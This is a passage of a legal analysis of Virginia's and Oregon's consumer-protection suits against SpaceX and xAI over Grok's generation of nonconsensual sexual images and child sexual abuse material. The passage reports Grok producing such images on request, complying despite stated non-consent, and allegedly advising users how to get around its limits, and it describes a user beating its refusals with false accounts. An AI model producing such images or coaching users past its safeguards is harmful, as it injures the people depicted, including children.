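A company's owner is not normally responsible for what the company does. The US Supreme Court restated this rule in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about who should pay to clean up a polluted chemical plant. To hold SpaceX responsible, the states would need one of four exceptions or alternatives to the rule.

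The simplest basis for suing SpaceX is **its own conduct** after February 2. It had owned Grok for almost ten months when the states sued, and both allege that the chatbot could still make nonconsensual intimate images in November. During that time, xAI also refused the Canadian privacy commissioner's request to suspend Grok Imagine and released a new image model. The states would have to show that SpaceX itself took part in such decisions or misled consumers.

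The plaintiffs should find it easier to show that SpaceX knew about the risk. In May it warned prospective investors about regulatory risks at xAI, including some connected with Grok, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). But that warning doesn't show that SpaceX took part in any misconduct by its subsidiary or made any promise to Grok's users.

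The states could also rely on the parent's **control of the subsidiary**. A parent can be liable if it directed the specific conduct that broke the law. Ordinary supervision, such as approving budgets or appointing directors, isn't enough.

Under *Bestfoods*, courts generally presume that someone with posts at both a parent company and its subsidiary is acting for the subsidiary when handling the subsidiary's business. A message from Musk about Grok's filters might therefore be evidence only against SpaceXSI, even though he is also SpaceX's chief executive. Instructions from SpaceX managers who had no job at SpaceXSI would be better evidence against SpaceX.

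**Successor liability** could reach back before February, which makes it attractive to the states. It depends on how SpaceX structured the purchase:

- If a buyer acquires a company's shares, the company keeps its own liabilities and the buyer usually doesn't take them on.
- If the two companies merge into one, the surviving company inherits the liabilities of both.
- If a buyer acquires only assets, it usually leaves the liabilities behind. The Virginia Supreme Court listed the traditional exceptions in *Harris v. T.I., Inc.* (1992). They apply when the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, when the sale was really a merger, when the buyer merely continues the old business, or when the sale was a fraud.

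SpaceX's prospectus shows that it formally absorbed X.AI Holdings Corp., the holding company at the top of the group, in February, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. Oregon is suing the companies below X.AI Holdings as businesses that still exist, so they have presumably kept their own liabilities. Even if X.AI Holdings merged into SpaceX, SpaceX may have inherited liability only for the holding company's own wrongdoing. The merger agreement should show whether X.AI Holdings did merge into SpaceX.

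The remaining option is to **treat the companies as one**, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Courts rarely do this. In *Amfac Foods v. International Systems & Controls* (1982), the Oregon Supreme Court required that the owner controlled the company, used that control improperly, and thereby left the plaintiff unable to get an adequate remedy from the company itself. Virginia's test is at least as strict. In *Cheatle v. Rudd's Swimming Pool Supply* (1987), its supreme court looked for proof that the company was a sham used to disguise wrongs or hide fraud. The judges in the current lawsuits might instead apply the law of the state where the subsidiary was incorporated, as many courts do.

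SpaceX has described its businesses to investors as closely connected. It wrote in its *S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, that buying xAI "unites" the two companies' capabilities. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) defines "we" as SpaceX and its subsidiaries. The states could quote both documents, but public companies routinely write this way, so the wording is weak evidence that SpaceXSI is a sham. Shared bank accounts or a subsidiary stripped of its money would be much more persuasive.

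xAI's holding company had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue when SpaceX bought the AI business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). If SpaceXSI could not pay a judgment, the last part of Oregon's test would be easier to meet. But SpaceX did not create those debts, and Oregon would still have to show that SpaceX's own improper conduct was the reason SpaceXSI couldn't pay.

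### Which route the states are taking

Both attorneys general publicly present SpaceX as a direct wrongdoer, which is the first of these routes. Virginia's complaint also groups the companies together, alleging that weak safeguards were a feature "for these defendants."

Grouping the companies may be reasonable at the start of a case, when only they know who made each decision. A court will eventually want evidence against each one, and SpaceX may ask for specific allegations much sooner. Direct liability is the states' best option for events after February 2. For the images Grok made in December and January, the states will probably need to establish successor liability or pierce the corporate veil, unless they can show that SpaceX was involved before it owned xAI.

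Virginia also named a parent company, ByteDance, in its suit against TikTok, according to the Virginia Attorney General's *Richmond City Circuit Court Rejects TikTok's Request to Dismiss Case*. That case is only a partial guide here. ByteDance created TikTok, so Virginia didn't have to explain how a parent could be liable for things that happened before it owned the company.

### Why the states want SpaceX in the case

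SpaceX has far more money than its AI business had in February. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $51.3 billion in cash on September 30, up from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025. By August it had set aside $354 million for litigation, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). That is less than 1 percent of its September cash. SpaceX might choose to pay a judgment against SpaceXSI to keep Grok running, but the states could force it to pay only if SpaceX were liable too.

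An injunction would also be harder to avoid if it named SpaceX, the parent company. Court orders generally bind the defendants and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey. If an order covered only SpaceXSI and X Corp., and SpaceX later moved Grok to another subsidiary, the states might have to argue that it still applied. Another reorganization is plausible, since X has changed owners twice since March 2025 and SpaceX's latest quarterly report mentions a possible combination with Tesla.

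As a defendant, SpaceX would have to answer the states' requests for documents directly. The states could ask for its research into xAI before the purchase and any later instructions about Grok. SpaceX may first object that courts in Virginia and Oregon have no authority over a Texas company.

Naming SpaceX as a defendant affects investors less than it might seem, because federal securities rules also require a public company to disclose important lawsuits against its subsidiaries. SpaceX might therefore have had to report these cases even if it weren't a defendant. It had already told investors in October that Virginia was considering action. Some shareholders wanted more information about the AI business well before that. In June, SOC Investment Group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had left out key details of the xAI purchase, including the departure of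 xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

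## Which state laws do the suits say were broken, and what must the states prove?

Virginia says the companies broke the Virginia Consumer Protection Act (VCPA), and Oregon says they broke its Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA). Both laws deal mainly with how businesses treat their customers and what they tell them, and neither makes it illegal to create a sexual image of someone without their consent. So besides showing that Grok made such images, the states must prove that the companies misled consumers about Grok and X or, in Oregon, that they supplied those products in some other way the law forbids.

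### Virginia's claim

Section 59.1-200 of the Virginia Code lists practices that a "supplier" may not commit in connection with a "consumer transaction." Virginia accuses the companies of falsely claiming to have "implemented and enforced safeguards" against consumers' "exposure" to harmful sexualized imagery, as Rankin reports. That accusation fits three items on the list:

- misrepresenting that goods or services have certain "characteristics, ingredients, uses, or benefits" (paragraph 5);
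- misrepresenting that they are "of a particular standard, quality, grade, style, or model" (paragraph 6);
- using "any other deception, fraud, false pretense, false promise, or misrepresentation" (paragraph 14).

A supplier is a business that sells, leases or licenses goods or services to consumers, or advertises them. A consumer transaction is the advertisement, sale, lease or license of something "to be used primarily for personal, family or household purposes." Using Grok only to draft contracts at work probably doesn't meet that definition, but most people on X use it for personal reasons. Because both definitions include advertising, Virginia can rely on what the companies told the public without finding a customer who bought something because of it.

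The VCPA's list of prohibited practices is about deception, and the act has no general ban on unfair practices or dangerous products. The allegation that xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" would therefore probably not be enough by itself, but it could show that what the companies said about their safeguards was untrue.

The untrue statement must also be one of fact. In *Lambert v. Downtown Garage* (2001), the Virginia Supreme Court rejected a claim under the Act because a dealer's description of a used car's past damage was an opinion. A court can test a statement that Grok refuses to undress real people, but probably not a statement that xAI cares about safety.

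Virginia does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. In *Owens v. DRS Automotive Fantomworks* (2014), the same court said that a consumer suing under the Act does not always have to show that a misrepresentation was knowing or deliberate. In *Ballagh v. Fauber Enterprises* (2015), it held that the consumer only has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred. Private customers brought both cases, but it would be odd for a court to demand more from the attorney general.

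Intent matters more for the civil penalty, which a court can impose only for "willful" violations. The Act does not define the word, but one way to prove willfulness is to show that a business continued a practice after the attorney general notified it by certified mail that the practice was illegal. If Jones sent such a letter before he sued, and the companies kept making the same statements, he could argue that their violations in the following weeks were willful. He would need other evidence of what people at the companies knew to prove that violations in January were willful. The companies could also avoid most liability by proving that a violation was a genuine error made despite reasonable procedures to prevent it.

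| What Virginia must prove | What it alleges | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant is a supplier | The companies operate X and developed Grok | SpaceX could answer that its subsidiaries supplied both products |
| The conduct was connected with a consumer transaction | Millions of Virginians have X accounts, and the companies profited from Grok's use in the state | Most accounts are free |
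| The companies misrepresented something | They said they had safeguards and enforced them, and X announced new limits in January | Some safeguards existed, and some statements covered only one product |
| The violation was willful (for penalties) | Weak safeguards were "a feature," part of a plan to win users | Some of the evidence fits carelessness equally well |

### Oregon's three theories

Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features, failing to disclose known risks and engaging in practices it calls "unconscionable," according to Silverman. The companies had some warning that the state would apply its general business law to AI. Regulatory Oversight's *Oregon AG Rosenblum Issues AI Guidance for Businesses* (2025) describes guidance that Rayfield's predecessor, Ellen Rosenblum, issued almost a year before xAI opened its image tools to everyone. The guidance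 reminded businesses that the UTPA covers AI, but an attorney general's guidance doesn't bind a court.

Oregon's misrepresentation theory is the closest to Virginia's case. The UTPA, in ORS 646.608(1)(e), forbids a business to claim that its goods or services have "characteristics, ingredients, uses, benefits, quantities or qualities" that they lack. Oregon must prove that the companies made such a claim about a consumer product in the course of their business, and that it was untrue. The state cites X's stated policies and xAI's rules against exploiting children, but says Grok lacked red-teaming, filtering and monitoring.

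Oregon's definition of a representation is unusually broad, covering conduct as well as words, and even "a failure to disclose a fact." Rayfield could therefore argue that offering an image editor to the public without a warning implied that it had the usual protections. That would help him with products the companies said very little about. Virginia's Act has no equivalent definition, so Jones depends more on particular statements.

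The nondisclosure theory appears to rest on a narrower part of the UTPA. ORS 646.608(1)(t) requires a business to disclose any "known material defect or material nonconformity" when it delivers a product. Oregon has to prove four things about each defendant it accuses under that provision:

- it delivered goods or services to consumers;
- the product had a defect serious enough to matter;
- it knew about the defect at the time;
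- it did not tell consumers.

Oregon can cite xAI's CyberTipline reports from 2025 as evidence of knowledge. The internal warnings that former employees have described might be better evidence, because they were about the tools themselves.

This theory requires a defect that the companies concealed. Rayfield's statement that they considered the lack of safety measures "a feature, not a bug" could make that harder to prove, because xAI advertised spicy mode openly. Oregon can answer that xAI advertised sexual content without disclosing how poorly Grok protected real people and children. That answer is persuasive for December, but weaker for people who signed up after mid-January, by which time the problem had been on front pages around the world.

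The timing of "delivery" is also a problem for Oregon, because someone who opened a Twitter account in 2012 received the service long before Grok existed. Oregon will presumably argue that an online service is delivered continuously, or at least again whenever the company adds a major feature.

### What counts as unconscionable

The UTPA forbids "any unconscionable tactic" in selling, renting or disposing of goods or services. Its examples mostly concern a business that exploits its own customer, such as by knowingly taking advantage of the customer's ignorance or knowingly letting the customer enter a transaction that will bring no material benefit. Courts can also recognize tactics that are not on the list.

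Silverman reports the allegation that the companies knew people could use generative image tools to make CSAM and NCII but released Grok without adequate protection. Most people would call that unconscionable in the everyday sense, but the main alleged victims were the people in the pictures, who may not have been customers. Oregon could instead argue that the companies exploited account holders' ignorance by letting them post family photographs without telling them what Grok could do with the images. That argument fits the statutory examples better, although it moves the focus away from the worst conduct.

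Unconscionability is probably the hardest of Oregon's theories to prove, but the UTPA's catch-all ban on other "unfair or deceptive conduct" applies only when the attorney general has already adopted a rule describing the conduct. Without such a rule, unconscionability is the most obvious way to challenge Grok's design, as opposed to what the companies said about it.

To win civil penalties, Oregon must also prove that the violations were willful. Under the UTPA, a violation is willful if the business "knew or should have known" that its conduct broke the law, so Oregon doesn't have to prove that the companies actually knew. Virginia may have to prove more, because its Act doesn't define willfulness.

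### How the "zero tolerance" promise fits both laws

X told the public that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and xAI's published policies prohibited it. Oregon argues that the platforms did not provide the protection consumers were led to expect. Jones similarly said that xAI and X had repeatedly promised consumers protection from abuse and that this "was false," Stanciuc reports.

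Whether the promise was false depends on what "zero tolerance" meant. The companies could say it means that X forbids such material and acts when it finds it. On that reading, the existence of forbidden images doesn't make the statement untrue. The CyberTipline reports would then help the companies, because reporting suspects is part of a zero-tolerance policy.

The best argument the states can make is that an ordinary reader would expect more from a promise not to tolerate this material, including that X's own chatbot would not make it. A platform cannot inspect every picture before a user posts it, but the company that builds an image generator decides what protections it has. Grok also posted many of its pictures on X. The promise is hard to believe if the company's own product was making the material and xAI had omitted protections that other developers used.

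The states still need evidence about children, and the published estimates don't measure child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation's report of criminal images that appeared to come from Grok Imagine is closer to the evidence they need. To connect that report to X's promise, the states would have to show that the tool made the images and that better safeguards would have prevented them.

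In Virginia, the policy could be a "false promise" under paragraph 14, or a misstatement about the characteristics of the service. X Corp. would probably reply that "zero tolerance" is too vague to be a statement of fact. Virginia's claim would be stronger if it also cited a specific statement, such as one that X had tools to detect CSAM and used them on Grok's images.

In Oregon, the same policy would be a representation about the qualities of X and Grok. If the court reads it as a description of how the companies behaved, the state can test it against their records. The court might also consider what the policy omits, because a policy that mentions zero tolerance but not known gaps in the image generator could mislead even if every word is true.

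An X user who had never read the platform's child-safety policy would have serious trouble winning damages in a private suit under the VCPA. She would have to show a loss "as the result of" a violation, and the *Owens* court treated reliance on the misrepresentation as part of that. The attorney general is in a better position because the VCPA says he does not have to prove damages to get an injunction, and its section on civil penalties doesn't mention reliance.

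Oregon's law is even clearer that a state prosecutor does not need to prove "actual confusion or misunderstanding." In *State ex rel. Rosenblum v. Living Essentials* (2023), a case about advertising for the drink 5-hour Energy, the Oregon Supreme Court held that the state did not have to show that a misrepresentation would matter to people's buying decisions. Rayfield could therefore win on the "zero tolerance" policy without producing any Oregonians who had read it, though such witnesses would still be useful because he has asked for a jury.

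### Account holders and the people in the pictures

A man who asks Grok for a sexual picture of his neighbor is plainly a consumer, because he used the service. If he got the picture he wanted, nobody deceived him about what it could do. The neighbor suffered the harm, but if she has no X account, she bought nothing, agreed to nothing and may never have seen anything the companies published.

Jones and Rayfield avoid this problem by presenting ordinary account holders as the people deceived. Jones says the companies falsely reassured millions of Virginians, and the Oregon Department of Justice also objects that the operators promoted both products as safe. An account holder could have posted photographs because she trusted those assurances, or come across sexual images that she thought X kept out. The second is the "exposure" in Virginia's claim.

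This account fits the statutes well and lets the states represent far more people than Grok depicted. But in a consumer case, a fake nude picture is evidence that a promise was false, and the legal injury is being misled about a website's safety. That injury is milder than the one that caused the outcry, which was finding a fake nude picture of yourself on the site.

A person who had an X account and appeared in an image fits both descriptions, so witnesses like her would help the states. She can say what X promised, why she posted the photo and what happened to it. A victim without an account can describe only what happened to her photo, but her testimony could still help prove that the safeguards failed.

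Oregon's definition of trade is broad enough to let a court consider harm to people who don't use X, because it includes commerce "directly or indirectly affecting the people of this state." Better safeguards would also protect nonusers, whoever the nominal plaintiff was. But a company can sometimes correct a deception by changing its words. If X withdrew its promises and described Grok's weaknesses candidly, account holders would no longer be misled, but a stranger could still upload a nonuser's photograph.

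Lawsuits by the people depicted deal with their injuries more directly. SpaceX faces more than a dozen of them, according to Claims Journal. In the January *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI, a woman called Jane Doe says Grok "humiliates and sexually exploits women and girls." She objects to the undressing itself, regardless of what xAI had told its users. For their consumer claims, the states must prove a false statement or another forbidden business practice, but no victim has to prove what she lost.

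### Whether a free account is a consumer transaction

Most people pay nothing to use X, so the companies could argue that these users have not entered into a transaction and that a law about buying and selling doesn't cover them.

Virginia seems to have anticipated this. Its complaint says SpaceX gained commercial benefits from Grok's use in the state, including "benefits in the form of data collected from consumers" (Willis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images*). On this view, users give their information and attention in exchange for the service, and the companies can use both to earn advertising revenue or improve their products.

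The VCPA's wording gives Virginia two further arguments. The act covers a "license" as well as a sale, and X licenses its software to users through its terms of service. The act also covers advertising, and X and xAI sell subscriptions, so a statement promoting Grok as safe could count as advertising a paid service even if the person reading it has a free account.

The paywall of January 9 helps Virginia here. Once X required a subscription to use the @grok account's image features, at least some of the people using them were paying customers, so the companies cannot easily describe that part of Grok as free. The paywall doesn't help Virginia for December, when those features were free.

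Virginia's case against TikTok, which is free to most of its users, is encouraging for the state. The Richmond judge who let it proceed found that the state had sufficiently alleged multiple VCPA violations, according to a local news report quoted by the legal blog Xira. But the judge did not make a final ruling that every free account is a consumer transaction, and another judge of the same court could disagree.

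Indiana courts have disagreed about this question. In 2023, a trial judge dismissed part of the state's case against TikTok on the ground that downloading a free app was not a consumer transaction. The Indiana Court of Appeals reversed that decision in 2024, reasoning that users gave TikTok their personal data in exchange for access. That reasoning fits Virginia's complaint, but the ruling is useful only as an example, because Indiana's statute covers any "other disposition" of a service, a phrase missing from Virginia's definition.

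Oregon should have less trouble showing that its law covers free accounts. The UTPA defines trade as advertising, offering or distributing goods or services, "whether by sale, rental or otherwise," and "otherwise" easily covers a free account. The companies might do better against the unconscionability theory, which concerns "selling, renting or disposing of" a product. Oregon would have to persuade the court that giving people access to Grok counts as disposing of it.

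Jones refers to millions of Virginians with X accounts, but some may have joined before Grok existed, use X for work or rarely open it. He can prove a violation without showing that all of them were misled, but he may need to be much more precise when he asks the court to count violations.

### Do the complaints also invoke CSAM laws?

The states appear to be suing SpaceX only under consumer law, not under laws against CSAM, though headlines about child sexual abuse images can suggest otherwise. The legal journalist Chris Geidner lists the VCPA and the UTPA as the laws at issue, and Rankin and Claims Journal also describe the suits as consumer-protection cases. According to Silverman, Oregon wants a ruling that the defendants violated the UTPA.

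Child sexual abuse material is still central to the evidence. The states may have to prove that Grok made some, because that would help show that promises about child safety were false. They might also cite criminal laws to explain why the missing safeguards mattered, but neither step would add a separate claim under those laws.

Attorneys general Jones and Rayfield seem to have relied only on laws against unfair and deceptive practices, though they could have framed the matter differently. In its August 2025 request for an investigation, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited those laws along with the federal children's privacy law and state laws that criminalize AI-generated CSAM.

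### Why the states chose consumer law

Laws on sexual images mostly target the person who spreads them. Virginia's main statute on the subject, section 18.2-386.2, covers fabricated nude images of recognizable people. It applies to someone who maliciously shares or sells such an image with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. Oregon's law, which the state extended to digitally created images in 2025, also requires a harmful purpose, such as an intent to humiliate.

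Those requirements fit a former partner seeking revenge much better than a company whose software answers millions of requests. Proving that xAI wanted to harass each person in the pictures would be close to impossible. Virginia's statute also protects online service providers from responsibility for "content provided by another person." A prosecutor could argue that Grok, not another person, provided the image, but the case would then start with a difficult dispute.

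Many of the pictures would fall outside those laws anyway. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini, for example, may be degrading without showing nudity. Under the consumer laws, such a picture can still help prove that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, depending on what they had promised.

CSAM laws would raise similar problems about knowledge, and a criminal case would need stronger proof than a consumer suit does. Much of the consumer law case is also based on the companies' own statements, which may help the states with Section 230, the federal law that limits platforms' liability for other people's content.

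A state that relies on a newer, more specific law may have to spend the first months of its case defending the law itself. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology on websites and apps, and SpaceXSI sued the state over the ban in federal court, according to *Virginia, Oregon attorneys general lodge suits over Grok images* (So, 2026). The VCPA and the UTPA are decades old, and the companies would have a hard time getting either struck down as a whole.

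The drawback of using consumer law is that the states must connect the image to a false assurance, a hidden defect or an unconscionable tactic, whereas a law against nudification tools addresses the making of the image. A competitor that offered the same tool with no safety promises might be harder to sue, particularly in Virginia.

### What the federal Take It Down Act covers

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, including realistic AI fakes, subject to conditions that differ for adults and children. That part of the Act took effect when President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, so it was already in force when Grok was posting sexualized pictures in January.

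The Act also requires platforms that host users' content to have a process for removing these images. When a depicted person, or someone acting for them, makes a valid request, the platform must take the image down within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. Platforms had a year to prepare before this duty became enforceable on May 19, 2026.

The removal duty was written for platforms like X. A victim can ask X to remove a fake nude image even if she has no account, an option that the states' consumer claims do not give nonusers. Even an image from January could qualify if it was still on X when the duty began. It is less clear whether the duty covers the standalone Grok app, since the app's main purpose is to generate content for a user, not to provide a forum where users post their own.

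There are large gaps, as the pictures at issue in the lawsuits show:

| Situation | Does the Take It Down Act help? |
|---|---|
| Someone posts a realistic fake nude of a real person on X | Yes. The depicted person can demand removal, and the poster may have committed a crime |
| Grok posts a picture of a real person in a bikini | Generally not, because the Act covers nudity and sexually explicit content |
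| A user makes a fake nude in the Grok app and keeps it private | No, because the Act deals with publication |
| A company releases an image generator with weak safeguards | Not directly, because the Act sets no design standards for such tools |
| A company makes false claims about its safeguards | No, though other laws may apply |

Grok's automatic posts may also be hard to prosecute under the criminal provisions if no employee saw the images first. A user asked for each image, Grok made it, and the @grok account published it, but a prosecutor would have to show that a particular person or company knowingly published it.

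Virginia and Oregon cannot enforce the removal provisions, because Congress assigned that to the Federal Trade Commission. Full compliance would not answer the states' complaints either, because X could remove every qualifying image within 48 hours and still have misled people about how easily Grok would make another.

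## How has SpaceX answered, and what do critics of the suits say?

SpaceX blames the people who misused Grok. SpaceXSI said so on November 23, the day the states announced their suits, and xAI had made the same argument in July, when it sued one of its own users. The argument is reasonable when applied to determined criminals, but it doesn't address most of what the states allege about Grok's design and marketing. Hardly anyone outside the company seems to have published criticism of the suits.

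### What SpaceXSI said on November 23

SpaceXSI posted its statement on X and emailed it to Newsweek, where Silverman quotes most of it. The company began by condemning sexual images of minors and explicit images of people who had not consented. The states agree, so this doesn't answer any of their claims.

The company then said that people who tried to make this material did so "by deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and worked aggressively to get around the safeguards. The first claim is plausible, since xAI's terms prohibited such material, but how hard users had to work to get around the safeguards is in dispute.

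SpaceXSI also said it "acted promptly" to tighten its protections when people misused Grok Imagine "earlier this year." xAI introduced its paywall nine days after the surge in image-making began on December 31, and X announced its ban on revealing edits two weeks after the surge began. That is fairly quick for a change to a large product but slow when Grok was posting an estimated 270,000 sexualized images a day. The phrase "earlier this year" also leaves out the December 2025 release and the consumer groups' complaint of August 2025.

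The company also described its current filters, said it acts against offenders' accounts and notifies the police, and called for prosecution "to the fullest extent of the law."

### Which allegations it left alone

| What the states allege | What SpaceXSI said about it |
|---|---|
| Grok lacked filters on prompts and outputs | It has both now; nothing about December 2025 |
| The companies failed to deal promptly with ways around the limits | It acted promptly and keeps adjusting its protections |
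| Grok can still make NCII | Its protections are "designed to refuse" requests for explicit images |
| xAI used spicy mode to attract users | Nothing |
| Grok's system prompt told it to assume good intent | Nothing |
| Promises about safety misled the public | Nothing about whether they were accurate |
| Grok advises users on getting around its limits | Nothing |
| Nobody independent tested Grok adequately | Nothing |

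The careful phrase "designed to refuse" describes what the protections are for without promising that they always work, so one abusive image would not prove it false. Musk's reported assurance that Grok could no longer make such images was much riskier, because one new image would disprove it.

SpaceX did not admit the allegations by leaving them out of its press statement. With two new lawsuits against it, the company has good reasons to keep a statement short, and it will have to respond to the complaints in court. But the allegations about the system prompt and spicy mode were not new to SpaceX. In March, Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm representing three victims, had announced a class action that made both.

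The company's answer weakens Virginia's case least, because even if users broke all of xAI's rules, X could still have misled people about how well Grok enforced them.

### The lawsuits against Grok users

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, in federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors, as Brittain reported in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’* (2026). He had not publicly responded to the suit when The Next Web covered it in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026).

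xAI says Harwood broke its terms of service by using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of adults and minors into sexually explicit images. It wants a declaration that he broke the terms and an unspecified sum in damages, according to Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. It also wants a court order banning him from the platform for good.

The most ambitious part of xAI's claim relies on an indemnification clause in its terms, in which users promise to cover certain losses the company suffers. xAI argues that the clause requires Harwood to pay for lawsuits his victims bring against the company, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). One man probably couldn't cover much of that cost, but a win would still help xAI because the company could cite the ruling whenever a victim sued.

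By November 23, the company had sued at least four men charged with using Grok to make CSAM, Raw Story reports, citing Politico. Harwood seems to be the only one named in news coverage, so it is unclear where the company sued the others or on what claims. Police arrested three other men along with Harwood, but it is unconfirmed whether they are the other defendants. No court appears to have ruled in any of the four cases.

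xAI has also used its terms against someone who says she is a victim. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the company in January over nonconsensual images that she says Grok made of her. xAI sued her in Texas, alleging that she had breached its terms by filing her case in New York. She called this "jurisdictional bullying," according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

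### How the Harwood case helps the company, and how it may not

xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities, that Grok refused his requests, and that he kept trying. The Next Web points out that xAI does not argue that Grok is incapable of making the material. Its argument is that Grok's safeguards worked at first and a determined user defeated them. If that is accurate, Harwood is a good example of the "bad actors" in the November statement.

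The case also follows through on a threat Musk made in January, when he posted that anyone making illegal content with Grok would face the "same consequences as if they upload illegal content." The complaint opens with a screenshot of that post, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*.

That comparison is open to question because a company has more control over a picture when its own software makes it. A platform can only decide whether to host a picture the user already has, but the company behind Grok has a chance to stop Grok from making one. The user may deserve the same punishment for uploading a picture as for asking Grok to make it.

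If Harwood never contests xAI's suit against him, the company could win without anyone testing its account of the safeguards. He is facing criminal charges, so he has good reason to say little in a civil case. Even a contested win would establish only that he broke a contract, not how Grok responded to the millions of other people who used it.

The suit could help Virginia and Oregon, which may need to prove that Grok made CSAM, because xAI has now alleged in a court filing that it did. Musk wrote in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. He may have been honest about what he knew then, but the company can no longer easily suggest that such images don't exist.

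### How well xAI has reported offenders

In the Harwood complaint, xAI says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, which led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. Investigations take time and many suspects may live abroad, so the ratio doesn't necessarily mean the reporting was poor.

The number of reports is harder to explain. In April, Fernández, the xAI executive who wrote to Senator Grassley, put the total for the year so far at just over 127,000. The total should have been higher by July, but xAI's figure was more than 50,000 lower. The July count may leave out old reports that xAI resubmitted in January, or it may cover a narrower kind of report. If resubmissions explain the gap, they probably inflated Oregon's January total too.

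A lawsuit by several victims raises a more serious concern, that xAI may have reported an offender without giving the authorities what they needed to find him. One plaintiff, from Wyoming, says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images of her as a child. She alleges that xAI reported the matter to NCMEC in February but sent only the original photograph, and that it did not respond when the police asked for the generated images and information that would have identified him. Techdirt quotes these allegations, which no court has tested.

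### Is the user or the designer responsible?

The states reply that the company could foresee this misuse and should have designed Grok to prevent it. Jones accuses the company of putting "growth and engagement over safety," in the words of a press release from the Virginia Attorney General's Office. Rayfield told CBS News that, to gain market share, the company had deliberately built a model that could undress people. Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026) reports that Jones called the tool's ease of use jarring.

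New Mexico has since made a similar argument. On December 1 it became the third state to sue over Grok, as Willis reported in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (2026), and it named Musk personally. Attorney General Raúl Torrez said technology companies cannot "expose children and families to foreseeable harm" and then deny responsibility. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), the state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the defendants, but its announcement does not give dates. Warnings before the December 2025 release would be much more damaging than warnings after it.

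Both sides could be right about responsibility. A person who makes CSAM commits a crime however easy the software made it, but that does not excuse a company that ignored an obvious danger. American product-liability law has long allowed manufacturers to be held responsible for harm from misuse they could reasonably have foreseen.

But every company that makes an image generator can predict that some people will abuse it, so foreseeability can't settle the matter. The better question is whether xAI took reasonable precautions, and even a clear answer would not by itself win a consumer-protection case.

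### How much effort did users need?

The company's position would be strongest if most of the abusive images came from a few people who kept trying after Grok refused, while the states' would be strongest if many ordinary users got such images on their first plain request.

So far, the public evidence mostly favors the states. In Reuters' January tests, Grok complied with most requests even though the reporters told it the people pictured did not consent. But the reporters did not ask for explicit images, so the tests are weaker evidence of how hard it was to make the worst material.

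Some evidence about that material comes from the Wyoming case. The plaintiffs' lawyer told NPR (2026) that, according to the police, the stepfather had chosen Grok because it responded more readily than other AI models. This is a secondhand account of one man's reasons, from a lawyer suing the company. It is consistent with Reuters' comparison of Grok with rival chatbots, but it doesn't show how often Grok refused him.

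Harwood, by contrast, allegedly worked hard to get around a safeguard, opening accounts under false names and persisting after refusals. The Next Web still asks whether a company should release a model that "a persistent amateur" can get to make this material. That is a fair question about the product, although a safeguard that stops everyone except the most persistent would prevent a great deal of harm.

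If xAI suspended most of the 52,222 accounts for trying to make sexual images, the problem went well beyond a few dedicated offenders. But the figure may include accounts suspended for other violations, and some suspended users may never have obtained an image.

The company's records could directly establish how much effort people needed to get abusive images from Grok. For a sample of those images, the records should show whether Grok had refused the same person earlier, how many attempts the person made and whether the person disguised the request. The states should ask for separate figures for December and for the months after January, because the effort required may have changed.

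Old versions of the terms of service would also be useful, because they could show when xAI banned "undressing or nudifying real persons." The Harwood complaint quotes that rule, which covers more than pornography. If xAI added it only after the January outcry, many of the people who made bikini pictures in December may not have deliberately violated the terms.

Musk's behavior makes those users harder to condemn. When Grok put him in a bikini, he replied "perfect," according to Techdirt. He was joking about a picture of himself, which is very different from undressing a stranger. Still, a user who saw the head of the company enjoying the feature could reasonably have thought it was partly meant for bikini edits.

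### Criticism of the two lawsuits

Very little criticism of the suits had appeared by early December. No named politician, legal scholar or industry group seems to have published an argument against them, whether over party politics, the states' use of Platkin's firm or their reliance on consumer law. Most of the commentary is critical of the company. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, mocked xAI for suing a customer over something its own tool had allowed.

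Jones and Rayfield are Democrats, and Musk spent more than $440 million on Republican candidates in the 2026 midterm elections, according to Raw Story, which does not suggest that this is why they sued. Torrez is also a Democrat, so no Republican attorney general has yet sued the company over Grok, though several signed the January letter accusing it of much the same conduct. Rayfield has not sued only Musk's company. Bearing Drift reports that Oregon sued OpenAI for $2 billion a week earlier, over claims that ChatGPT endangered children.

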